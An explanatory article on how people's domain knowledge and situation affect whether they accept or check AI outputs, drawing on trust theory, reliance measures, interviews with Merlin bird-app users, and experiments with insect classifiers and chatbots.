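# How domain knowledge and context shape whether people accept or verify AI outputs

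## What does it mean to accept, verify or trust an AI output?

The output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that advises people might be the name of the bird in a photograph, a mark over a suspicious patch on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), or a few paragraphs answering a question. Accepting an output means treating it as true or acting on it. Verifying, or checking, an output means taking some step to find out whether that particular output is correct before accepting it, such as comparing the photograph with a field guide or opening the source a chatbot cites. People who use the same system differ in how often they do either, and much of the difference comes from what they know about the subject and the situation they are in.

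Psychologists and engineers studied this question long before present AI systems existed, looking at pilots with autopilots and factory operators with automatic controllers. Management researchers separately studied trust between colleagues. Around 2020, there was a surge of experiments in which a computer gives advice and a person makes the final decision. The word "trust" appears throughout this work, but its meaning varies from paper to paper, which causes practical problems. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 of the newer experiments and concluded that how much people say they trust a system does not show whether they follow it at the right moments.

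### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most definitions of trust in AI go back to two papers, according to *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023). *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applies the idea to machines, defining trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose.

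Willingness is close to an intention, and an attitude comes a step earlier. According to *Trust Us*, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Lee and See's definition is more useful for AI outputs because it separates the attitude from what the person then does. Both definitions require something to be at stake. When volunteers rate a system in a laboratory task where mistakes have no consequences for them, Kim and colleagues would say that the questionnaire measures confidence rather than trust.

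The attitude of trust rests on beliefs about the other party, or perceived trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues list ability, benevolence (the other wants to do the truster good) and integrity (the other keeps to principles that the truster finds acceptable). Lee and See list counterparts for a machine, which are performance (how well it does the job), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). A user may hold one of these beliefs without the others, such as thinking an app accurate but doubting the motives of the company that sells it. Ability is also specific to a task. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee whom a firm would trust with technical analysis but would not send to meet an important customer, and they insist that the question "Do you trust them?" should be met with "trust them to do what?"

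Reliance is the behaviour of following an output. Lee and See place it at the end of a chain in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may decide that setting it up is not worth the effort. A person can also distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Lee and See also report an experiment that gives reason for caution about inferring behaviour from questionnaires. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

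Mayer and colleagues add a rule for when people act on trust. A person compares their trust with the risk they perceive, and goes ahead if the trust is greater. The same level of trust can therefore lead someone to accept an answer when little is at stake and refuse it when money or health depends on it. Mayer and colleagues also count monitoring as a sign that someone is *not* taking a risk on the other party. Applied to AI, this means that a user who verifies an output before accepting it takes little risk on the system in that instance, though even users who check often may think highly of it.

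### The system as a whole and the output in hand

Trust usually applies to a system, whereas acceptance is a decision about one output. Researchers use "calibration" to mean how closely a person's trust in a system, or reliance on it, matches the system's reliability. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities can lead to misuse. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost their benefits.

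Even well-calibrated trust does not settle what to do with a given output. Someone who correctly believes that a system is right nine times in ten can expect about ten errors in a hundred outputs but doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Lee and See describe trust as having high functional specificity when it follows the strengths and weaknesses of particular functions, as when a user trusts an app more with songs than with photographs. It has high temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. At its most specific, trust becomes a judgement about a single output, and that requires information about the output itself, not just the system's general accuracy.

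### Knowledge and context

Writers on AI often use "expertise" to cover several things. Domain knowledge is knowledge of the output's subject, such as birds, mammograms or contract law. Knowledge of AI is an understanding of how such systems work and tend to fail. Practice with the tool means having used it, learned what sort of photograph it handles well and seen some of its mistakes. A machine-learning engineer may be able to explain why blurred pictures cause errors but be unable to tell whether a bird in a photograph is a finch, and the reverse may be true of an ornithologist.

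Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of a bird identification app. They recorded domain and AI background separately and recruited people in all nine combinations of low, medium and high. They also treated skill in operating the app as a separate factor, one they thought research had hardly explored. Most studies measure expertise less carefully. Raees and Papangelis call for better measurement of expertise, but their own coding has one category for novices and another for "Domain/AI Users". Under that coding, 20 of the 22 experiments tested novices, so most of this literature provides little evidence about the effects of domain knowledge.

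Domain knowledge also has to match the output being checked. When a biologist asks a chatbot for a script to analyse some measurements, the output involves both programming and biology, and knowing one does not guarantee a competent check of the other. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) studies scientists who write programs for their research.

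Context means the features of a situation that affect the decision to check, such as the stakes, the difficulty of the case, the time and evidence available, and the reputation of the system's developer. Mayer and colleagues would add the balance of power between the parties and the alternatives open to the truster. Lee and See use the word more broadly, to include a person's history and the culture of a workplace or country, but a user's history is easier to treat as part of what the user knows. Knowledge and context still overlap somewhat. For example, two species may be hard to tell apart, a difficulty that is part of the context, but only someone who knows about it will see a reason to be careful.

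### Measuring reliance

The usual measure crosses two facts about each output: whether the AI was right, and whether the user accepted what it said.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong outputs. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Under-reliance means rejecting correct outputs. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct outputs that the user rejects.

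An invented example shows how the table is useful. An AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right. User A accepts all of them. User B rejects 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and 9 of the 90 right ones. User C rejects none of the wrong outputs and 17 of the right ones.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 81 | 73 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 9 | 17 |
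| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Over-reliance | 100% (10 of 10) | 20% (2 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) |
| Under-reliance | 0% (0 of 90) | 10% (9 of 90) | 19% (17 of 90) |

B and C have the same acceptance rate, so a researcher who recorded only that rate would take them for the same sort of user, even though B catches most of the errors and C catches none. B flags 80% of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) and mistakenly flags 10% of the right ones (the false-alarm rate).

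Whether A or B does better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, not just on the number of correct decisions. A makes 90 correct decisions and B makes 89, because B catches eight errors but raises nine false alarms. If accepting a wrong output does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right one, A's mistakes do 10*k* units of harm and B's do 2*k* + 9, so B does better once *k* exceeds 9/8. For a mushroom that someone means to eat, *k* is enormous. For a caption on a holiday photograph, it may well be below 1, and the calculation also leaves out the time B spent checking.

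Acceptance also does not show whether a person followed the AI or had already reached the same answer, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Many experimenters therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. Suppose the questions in the example are yes-or-no, and A answers each one before seeing the AI's answer. A's first answer is right on 60 of the 90 questions that the AI gets right, and on 6 of the 10 that it gets wrong. A and the AI then disagree on only 36 questions. A switches to the AI's answer on all 36, changing 30 answers from wrong to right and 6 from right to wrong.

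A stricter measure, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues, uses only those 36 cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes its four possible outcomes. A user whose first answer was wrong either switches to the AI's right answer or does not, and a user whose first answer was right either keeps it or switches to the AI's wrong answer. In the 30 cases where the first answer was wrong, A always switched to the right one, but in the 6 where it was right, A never kept it. The measure excludes the four questions that A and the AI both got wrong, although the two-by-two table counts them as over-reliance.

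Published figures for "over-reliance" therefore need some caution. One formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the number of times people abandoned a right first answer for a wrong one by the number of initial disagreements with the AI. That formula puts A's over-reliance at 6 of 36, or 17%, while the two-by-two table gives 100%. High figures also don't prove that the user is worse off. A got 66 answers right alone and 90 after following the AI blindly, which may be a sensible choice for someone with little domain knowledge if single errors do little harm.

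Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's probably also changes the behaviour under study. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which engaging with a task before seeing the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. Most of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review ask for an answer first, so they may understate over-reliance among ordinary users, who tend to see the AI's answer straight away.

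Rejection is ambiguous too. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants could either use the AI's verdict on a factual claim or "do more research", so they could decline an output without thinking it false. The table also doesn't show whether users checked the outputs. User A gets credit for 90 appropriate acceptances without having checked anything, which is why Ibrahim and colleagues want researchers to track verification directly, for instance by recording whether people open the sources. They add that accept-or-reject measures suit systems that return a single label. A chatbot's reply, however, may be partly right, and a reader can accept its argument but not its recommendation.

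### Automation bias

Automation bias, one explanation for over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. The term comes from aviation research of the 1990s, including work at NASA's Ames Research Center by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits with electronic displays, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described pilots' use of automated cues as a shortcut that replaces watchful searching for information. They distinguished omission errors, in which the person misses a problem because the automation gave no alert, from commission errors, in which the person acts on a wrong automated instruction. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The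 students with the aid responded far less reliably than those who had only the flight instruments, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000).

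## How do users of a bird identification app decide what to believe?

Unlike the students in the flight simulator, who had instruments that could expose the automated aid's mistakes, a birdwatcher using an app usually has to go and find such evidence, and can choose not to. Merlin, a free app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Kim and colleagues chose it for their interviews with 20 users because identifying thousands of species takes knowledge that most people lack, and the app's users range from complete beginners to professional ornithologists. Many expert systems have a narrower range of users. Hospitals give diagnostic software to clinicians, for example, so a study of its users would include few people without medical knowledge.

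Merlin's Photo ID, which came out in 2017 according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *The Story*, lists the species that best match a photograph. Sound ID followed in 2021. Devokaitis (2021), in *What's That Bird Song?*, explains that the software converts a recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its pitch and volume over time, and then classifies that picture much as Photo ID does a photograph. The app also uses records from eBird, the lab's database of sightings, to work out which species are likely at a given place and date. Each name comes with example photographs and recordings.

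### The interviews

Kim and colleagues posted a screening survey on a birding Discord server, in several Slack groups and on Twitter, and also wrote to Twitter users who had tweeted about Merlin. They then chose participants with as wide a range of bird and AI knowledge as they could.

| | Low AI knowledge | Medium AI knowledge | High AI knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low bird knowledge** | 3 people | 2 | 2 |
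| **Medium bird knowledge** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **High bird knowledge** | 2 | 3 | 2 |

People with low bird knowledge knew nothing about birds or had recently taken up birding. The medium group had a few years' experience or could name most local birds, and the high group had more years of experience or worked with birds. People with low AI knowledge knew nothing about AI or had heard of a few concepts, and two of them did not realise that Merlin used it. The medium group knew the basics or had taken a course, and the high group used, studied or worked with AI every day.

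The interviews took place by video call in July and August 2022 and lasted about an hour each. Eleven participants used the app several times a week, eight once a week and one once a month. The interviewers asked how accurate participants thought Merlin was, what they gained and lost when it was right or wrong, and how they knew whether it was correct. They finished with two imagined situations in which more depended on the answer.

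Kim and colleagues analysed the transcripts using abductive coding, which means moving back and forth between the data and existing theory. They read five transcripts, noted what stood out, and went to the literature on trust, where they found the model by Mayer and colleagues. They used that model and their early observations to write a codebook, a list of themes for labelling passages, and applied it to all 20 interviews. This is a good way to discover what reasons people give, but it cannot show how common each reason is among Merlin's users, and using the model will have steered the researchers towards some themes over others.

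### Trust in the app and doubts about its answers

Most participants said Merlin was right nine or ten times out of ten. They based this on their own experience, although one beginner reasoned that an app with so many users must be fairly accurate. They did not know how the developers had built it, so they judged its integrity by the reputation of the Cornell Lab, which 14 of the 20 named as the developer. They inferred good intentions from the birding community, where one participant said everybody tries to be accurate. Only two people were much less impressed. One said that Sound ID often made mistakes, and the other found Photo ID disappointing.

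Despite this good opinion, participants looked critically at individual identifications, as far as they were able, and accepted only some. Eight said they lost nothing material when Merlin was wrong, but 11 said errors disappointed or frustrated them because they cared about getting the bird right. Two worried that false sightings could harm science and conservation. So people may check answers even when a mistake costs them no money and endangers nobody.

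### How they checked

Six participants had rules of thumb for judging an answer, such as asking how likely the species was in that area. A participant with medium bird knowledge said that a common or slightly uncommon bird might be correct, but "if it's a super rare bird, then definitely not".

There is a sound statistical reason to be more cautious when an app names a rare bird than when it names a common one. The Philadelphia Vireo is an uncommon migrant over much of North America, and its song is extremely similar to that of the more common Red-eyed Vireo. Suppose an app analyses 1,000 vireo songs, 980 from Red-eyed Vireos and 20 from Philadelphia Vireos, and identifies 95% of each correctly while mistaking the rest for the other species. It will report a Philadelphia Vireo 68 times, and only 19 of those reports (28%) will be right. Of its 932 reports of Red-eyed Vireos, all but one will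 be right. The app's overall accuracy is 95%, but that figure greatly overstates the reliability of its Philadelphia Vireo reports.

The rule can also make users too sceptical. Merlin already takes local sightings into account, so a user who discounts a rare species may be counting the same evidence twice. Drew Weber, Merlin's project manager, told Audubon for *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes* that birders have probably under-detected Philadelphia Vireos in the past. If so, some of the surprising reports are correct, and a sceptic would reject them. Using the rule takes domain knowledge, as Kim and colleagues note, because the user has to know which species are rare locally, but a beginner who thinks to check can look this up.

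Participants also considered how hard the bird was to identify. One trusted Merlin more when the bird was fairly distinctive and less when it was a female warbler or sparrow. Birders call the many small species that even ornithologists struggle to tell apart "little brown birds." Judging how hard a bird is to identify takes more domain knowledge, because a beginner may not know that it has lookalikes.

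Three participants compared their own photograph or recording with the examples in the app. One matched field marks such as the shape of the bill. Another played the reference recordings until one sounded exactly like what they had heard. eBird tells Sound ID users to make this kind of comparison. It doesn't require knowledge of birds, although it is easier for people who know which features matter. But a wrong suggestion usually resembles the right one. A Red-eyed Vireo sounds much like the reference recording for a Philadelphia Vireo, so a user who plays only the suggested species may become more confident in a wrong identification. Comparing the suggested species with the species most similar to it would be a better test, but the user has to know which species those are.

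Some participants sought separate evidence. When Sound ID named a bird, two of them tried to see it, and when the identification came from a photograph, they listened for it. This is a stronger check because the colour of a wing, for example, is not in the recording. It requires enough domain knowledge to identify the bird by sight or by ear. Even then, the second identification may not be fully independent. In *The power of suggestion*, Ryan Nakano, a casual birder, writes that a name from Merlin cues him to look for that species.

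Three participants asked other people. One posted in online communities and also found expert birders' names on local eBird lists, then wrote to them on Facebook or LinkedIn. Asking requires contacts and patience but no domain knowledge, because the user relies on someone else's.

Zeng (2021), in *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, collected replies from birders on Reddit and the Chinese site DouBan about when they believed an app. A birder with decades of experience said that Merlin's errors were usually birds that were out of range, in the wrong habitat, or obviously wrong in some feature, such as the bill. Someone two months into the hobby compared the app's answer with a field guide, then looked up whether others had reported the species at that site and season, but had already noticed that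 this second check can fail because migrating birds stop in unexpected places. A first-year birder who used a different app, BirdNET, at first accepted only the identifications it labelled "almost certain". This check requires no knowledge of birds, but it depends on the label being accurate.

Another of Zeng's respondents used a field guide when they could tell what broad group a bird belonged to, and an app when they could not. This is sensible, but it means they consulted the AI mostly about birds for which they were least able to judge its answer.

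### People who could not check

Four of Kim and colleagues' participants, all with medium or high knowledge of birds, accepted the app's identifications only after verifying them. One never added a bird to their records based on Sound ID alone. Another almost always asked more experienced birders about an unfamiliar bird and waited for their confirmation.

If Merlin is right nine times in ten, a birder who discards ten unconfirmed answers loses about nine right ones to avoid one wrong one. That is worthwhile only if a false record bothers them more than nine times as much as a missing one. Keen birders may well feel that way about their life list, the record of all the species they have found. The unconfirmed answers are also probably less accurate than average, since a distant bird is harder for both the software and the birder to identify.

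Three participants with low bird knowledge, by contrast, said they could neither "validate" nor "reject" an answer, especially without other sources of information. One pointed out that they would have no way of knowing if Merlin misidentified a bird they couldn't see. Two of the three were in the high AI group and had detailed ideas about the data, model designs and training methods the app might use. This did not make up for their lack of bird knowledge, though two people is a very small sample.

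Being unable to judge single answers also limited how well these participants could judge the app as a whole. "As far as I know, it's been perfect", one said, adding that they didn't know enough to notice mistakes. Users who learn from experience lower their opinion of an app when they catch an error, so someone who catches none can use it for years without getting any better at estimating its accuracy. Kim and colleagues do not report what the three did with the answers they could not judge. At least one person in the low bird group, however, was among those with rules of thumb.

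The way Merlin is tuned makes the gap more important. Grant Van Horn, the lead developer of Sound ID, told Nakano for *The Power of Suggestion Part II* that before the team releases a species, the software should reach 90% precision (nine in ten of the names it gives are right) and 70% recall (it names the species seven in ten times that it calls). Raising one tends to lower the other, because software that names a bird only when the match is very close makes fewer mistakes but misses more birds. Van Horn said that the team had tuned Merlin for beginners, and that a version for eBird might have higher precision and lower recall. Merlin's setting suits an app meant to get people interested in birds, but it gives beginners more names, and more wrong ones, than the stricter setting would, and beginners are the least likely to spot the mistakes.

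### The sick bird and the game show

No participant described deciding against opening Merlin in ordinary use. The app is free and quick, and they could always reject its answer afterwards. Kim and colleagues therefore asked them to imagine two situations with higher stakes.

In one scenario, the participant finds a sick bird and takes it to a vet, who does not recognise the species and needs to know it to choose a treatment. Participants were asked whether they would recommend using Merlin, given that they and the vet would make the final decision. Some would. One called it "something that wouldn't hurt", since nobody in the room knew the answer anyway, and doubted that the app would confuse a baby hawk with a chickadee. Another thought it would get them close to the right answer but wanted to consult scientific sources and triple-check the result, because a misidentification could mean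 the wrong treatment. Two people chose the app largely because it was easy or felt like second nature, neither of which is a reason to think it correct.

The sceptics based their doubts on the situation. One said that if neither the participant nor the vet could name the bird, it must look ambiguous, and Merlin wouldn't be able to identify it either. The person who had found the app harmless to try also said that sick birds are often fledglings or juveniles, which are harder for everybody to identify. A participant with high AI knowledge suspected that the developers had trained Merlin on few pictures of sick birds, so it might do "something crazy" with one. AI knowledge was useful here because it gave the participant a reason to doubt Merlin's answer for any photo of a sick bird, even without knowing the species.

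The other situation was a game show in which contestants win or lose money by identifying birds from photographs or recordings, using only one resource. Several participants would use Merlin if they had to answer quickly, and otherwise a good field guide or other birders. Four would choose Merlin for sounds, because written descriptions of birdsong are hard to use. One of these four would rather search the web if shown a photograph, since they could guess the type of bird and then search by colour. A beginner preferred Merlin because they didn't know enough to describe a bird to a search engine. This person's lack of domain knowledge made them more dependent on the app, because it left them unable to check the app's answers and made the other resources harder to use.

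Kim and colleagues present the scenarios as evidence that people decide differently when stakes are high. The scenarios do show people thinking carefully, but each one changes more than the stakes. The sick bird is also harder to identify, and most of the recorded objections concern that difficulty. The game show adds time pressure for some participants and allows only one resource, which rules out the cross-checking participants normally relied on. A cleaner comparison would keep the bird the same and vary only what happens if the answer is wrong. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants faced no consequences for their answers.

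### Human, AI and context factors

Kim and colleagues sorted everything that seemed to affect participants' trust into three groups.

| Group | Factors |
|---|---|
| **Human** | Domain knowledge; ability to assess the AI's outputs; ability to assess how good the AI is; ability to use the AI |
| **AI** | Ability; integrity; benevolence; popularity; familiarity; ease of use |
| **Context** | Task difficulty; perceived risks and benefits; other features of the situation; reputation of the domain; reputation of the developers |

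Kim and colleagues don't weight the factors or claim that the list is complete, and the factors depend on one another. In their account, domain knowledge influences the other three human factors and, as with the female sparrow, a user's sense of how difficult the task is. The developers' reputation also affected users' beliefs about the AI's integrity. An experiment that varied one factor at a time would miss much of this dependence.

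The influence of domain knowledge surprised Kim and colleagues, who had seen little discussion of it in research on trust in AI. They suggest domain knowledge would matter more in medicine, where patients and regulators may have to judge a system that only clinicians can check. But findings from a bird identification app may not apply to medicine, where a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask a doctor.

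### Does the app fail where people fail?

The rule about little brown birds and several of the doubts about the sick bird are based on the assumption that birds that are hard for people to identify are also hard for Merlin. Kim and colleagues warn that this may be wrong, citing research in which computer vision models recognise images differently from the human brain and make different mistakes. They could not test the assumption because they had no access to Merlin's models.

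Field tests suggest that Sound ID's identifications are mostly correct, but that it makes fewer detections than people do. *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys*, by Goodman, summarises a 2023 comparison of people and Merlin in 144 paired surveys. People made 382 detections and Merlin made 222. Accuracy was closer, with 92% of people's identifications correct and 86% of Merlin's. Merlin reported 12 species that were not there. It also correctly identified four species that the people missed, while they correctly identified eight that Merlin missed.

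The two vireos are hard for both people and software to identify, but a birder seems less likely to make some of the software's other errors. Goodman mentions red squirrels identified as Hairy Woodpeckers and loud human voices identified as Fish Crows. According to Audubon, Merlin analyses sound in three-second pieces, so when a mockingbird imitates another species, Merlin often identifies it as that species. A person who keeps listening may hear the bird switch from one imitation to the next. Van Horn adds that the training recordings are skewed towards the eastern United States, so the software is better at identifying birds from there, regardless of which birds a human expert would find difficult.

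Merlin also does well on some sounds that people find hard. Weber's team has seen more detections of high-pitched species such as the Blackpoll Warbler, which birders with hearing loss easily miss. A user who expects the app to struggle with the same birds as people do would be too suspicious of those detections, and not suspicious enough when it reports a squirrel as a Hairy Woodpecker, which is neither a great rarity nor a little brown bird. Users would judge the app's answers better by drawing on experience of its own mistakes, but they must first recognise those mistakes, which is easier for people who know birds.

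Goodman found that two devices running Merlin side by side produced different lists of species in 57% of the surveys, perhaps because of the microphones or where the devices stood. Even a beginner could notice such a disagreement and have reason to doubt the identifications, though it wouldn't show which device was right.

### From 20 users to millions

The interviews cannot establish how large any of these effects are. Nobody recorded the participants using Merlin or established which of its answers were right, so it is unknown how often participants accepted wrong names or rejected right ones, or whether those who described careful checks caught more errors. People may also describe what they do at their most careful, particularly when an interviewer asks how they know that the app is correct. Each combination of bird and AI knowledge had only one to three people, so comparisons between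 groups are only suggestive. The grouping is also rough, since Kim and colleagues class one participant as high in bird knowledge but later mention the same person among those with little of it.

All 20 participants were current users, so the sample excluded people who had given up on Merlin. Recruitment probably favoured enthusiasts too, since someone who belongs to a birding Discord server has a reason to care about accuracy and people to ask. According to *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022), the same participants wanted practical help in working with the AI more than technical details about it, but casual users might want something else.

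Merlin has gained many users since then. Nearly 40 million people have installed it, and 16.3 million were active users in 2025, up 35% in a year, according to The Spokesman-Review's *App-driven birding attracts flocks of enthusiasts to Colombia*. Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026) reports that the app added 9.6 million new users in 2025 and that its Sound ID covers 2,066 species. On a single day in May 2026, 2.1 million people used the app, according to the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's *Birding reaches new highs on Global Big Day 2026* (2026). Many of the newcomers are presumably more like the three participants who couldn't judge an answer than the four who insisted on confirming it.

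Some users clearly accept answers with very little checking. Tim Carney, a volunteer who reviews eBird reports in Maryland, used to have to request more evidence for up to 50 reports of uncommon species in a typical migration season. He told Audubon that his workload had grown dramatically as more birders relied on Sound ID. After misidentifications by Merlin, other observers reported a Little Ringed Plover, which is native to Europe, in Arkansas and a Plush-crested Jay, which is native to South America, in a Michigan back garden. Checking a range map would have raised doubts about both. However, reviewers see the conspicuous failures and don't know how many people checked an unlikely answer and dropped it. When Audubon's article appeared, the eBird team did not yet know whether the reports had affected data quality.

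Cornell now also uses the model behind Photo ID to check observers' identifications. When an observer uploads a photograph to an eBird list, the model looks for every bird in the picture and gives each one a species name and a score. According to eBird, the observer sees a suggestion only if the model, with high confidence, rules out the reported species and identifies another species known to occur in that region on that date. If the observer and the model disagree, eBird recommends looking at field guides and other photographs, and keeping the original identification if it still seems right. The model's typical mistake is to miss a half-hidden bird and name a more visible one beside it.

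An observer could easily mistake the lack of a message from this system for confirmation. The system shows no message when the model's identification matches the observer's, but also when the model finds no bird, cannot identify the bird, or identifies a species that would be unusual for the place. The check also offers little protection to someone who got the name from Photo ID, because the same technology is likely to repeat the mistake. It should help most when people misidentified the bird themselves or attached the wrong picture.

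In July 2026, TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app* reported plans to let Merlin send identifications to eBird automatically. Cornell uses media from eBird lists to train Merlin, and eBird warns that the accuracy of those files directly affects the accuracy of the app. If neither the observer nor the reviewers catch a wrong label, it could therefore be used to train Merlin and lead the app to repeat the error.

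A later experiment looked at whether using Merlin helps people learn what they need to know to check its identifications. In *Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers' Learning?*, Pankiv and Kloetzer (2024) studied people with no birding background. One group identified birds with Merlin, another used eBird and had to search for the information themselves, and a control group did no birding. Nakano reports that the eBird group did better than the Merlin group on a final test of bird knowledge, but that 26% of the eBird group did not pass and finish the test, compared with 6% of the Merlin group. If the less interested people dropped out of the eBird group, those who remained would have scored higher anyway, so the difference in learning may be smaller than it looks. The experiment also did not test whether people who had learned more about birds would catch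 more of Merlin's mistakes.

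## Can people without domain knowledge tell when the AI is wrong?

Some Merlin users could not judge the app's answers, and so could not judge the app. The same problem should arise with any system whose users cannot recognise its errors.

### The missing error signal

A new user starts with some level of trust, perhaps from the developer's reputation or from similar software. The user compares each answer with other evidence, such as their own knowledge, a reference book or what happens next. If the answer contradicts evidence they are sure of, they count an error and trust the system a little less; otherwise, they count a success. Someone who doesn't know the subject and never learns the right answer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, so they count both as successes, and their trust stays roughly where it began no matter how bad the system is.

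Suppose a system is right on a share *a* of its outputs, and a user doubts a share *h* of the wrong outputs (the hit rate) and a share *f* of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The user will then doubt a share (1 − *a*)*h* + *af* of all outputs. If *h* and *f* are equal, this comes to *h* whatever the value of *a*, so the user learns nothing about the system's accuracy from using it, however suspicious or trusting they are. They can learn only if they doubt wrong outputs more often than right ones, and the smaller the difference, the longer it takes.

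### An experiment with insects

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, compared how people with and without domain knowledge responded to a poor image classifier. They analysed data from 111 of the 116 people they recruited, excluding the rest for data errors or signs of inattention. The novices were university students, mostly in computing, who knew little or nothing about entomology, the study of insects. The experienced participants were students and practitioners in entomology or related fields who had taken at least a year of university coursework in the subject.

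Everyone saw the same 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, some easy to identify and some hard. The classifier was simulated. An entomologist on the research team labelled the photographs, and the team arranged for 19 labels to be right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. One metalmark butterfly, for instance, was labelled a brown argus. The entomologist also highlighted the parts of each picture that she would use to identify the animal, and participants were shown these highlights as the system's explanation. In each group, some participants saw all the right labels first and the others saw all the wrong ones first. Participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs and estimated its accuracy at the end.

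Whether novices saw the correct labels or the errors first made no significant difference to their trust, but it did affect the trust of experienced participants. Novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders, and their trust did not change much as its performance collapsed or improved. Experienced participants who saw the correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it when the errors began, and 21 of the 28 described this change in their written comments. Those who saw the errors first had lower average trust than any other group. Their trust ratings rose only slightly when the labels became correct, and they gave lower estimates of accuracy than experienced participants who saw the same labels in the opposite order. Of these 27 people, eight wrote that their trust had increased a little, 11 that they had never trusted the system, and five that their trust had fallen,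 even though the system had improved.

A simple tally would have given an accuracy of 47.5% in either order. Domain knowledge therefore seems to have helped people notice errors without making them good at estimating how often they occurred. The people who saw the errors first may still have had good reason to remain distrustful. They had seen 21 mistakes in a row, and even after the 19 correct labels that followed, the system had been right less than half the time. One of them noticed the improvement but found the earlier misidentifications "too scandalous" to forgive. An entomologist can reasonably hold an absurd mistake against a system more than a subtle one, but a novice can't tell the two apart.

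Nourani and colleagues offer novices' inability to identify errors as a possible explanation. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly. Participants rated their confidence in each label, but the ratings were meant to focus attention on the pictures, and the paper does not report how many errors each group caught. Most of the novices also studied computing, so the groups differed in more than their knowledge of insects.

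The explanations probably made the novices' task harder than it would be with a real classifier. When a real classifier gets a picture wrong, its explanation may highlight a leaf or the background, which even a novice could find odd. The entomologist's highlights always marked sensible parts of the animal, even when the label was wrong. Participants were also told to consult the highlights if they didn't recognise the animal.

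The experiment shows how people rated a system rather than how they checked it, because nobody had to act on a label or could look anything up. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) did observe checking among 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. Experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied and pasted it or reviewed only its surface. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding, such as careful review, also tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

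### What happens when people learn the right answers?

If novices keep trusting an AI because they never find out about its errors, telling them the right answers should lower that trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this with chatbots in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They got 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

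When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the always-right chatbot accepted its answer to the last question, compared with 80% for the half-right chatbot and 61% for the always-wrong one. In a second experiment, with 128 students and no such feedback, the rates were 90%, 88% and 89% respectively, so four wrong answers in a row did not noticeably reduce the chatbot's influence.

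The first two experiments took place at different times, so Jones and colleagues ran a third that randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the chatbot that had previously been right persuaded 67% of people to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21% for the one that had previously been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that people need feedback to adjust how much they rely on a chatbot, although five short conversations with a chatbot instructed to persuade are not much like ordinary use.

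Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the chatbot from the first question, and that this reliance mostly fell when they saw mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and to trust the chatbot more as it proved itself. The lack of a signal that the AI is wrong is therefore more harmful than if people started out wary, because users who never learn of errors will tend to keep trusting it heavily.

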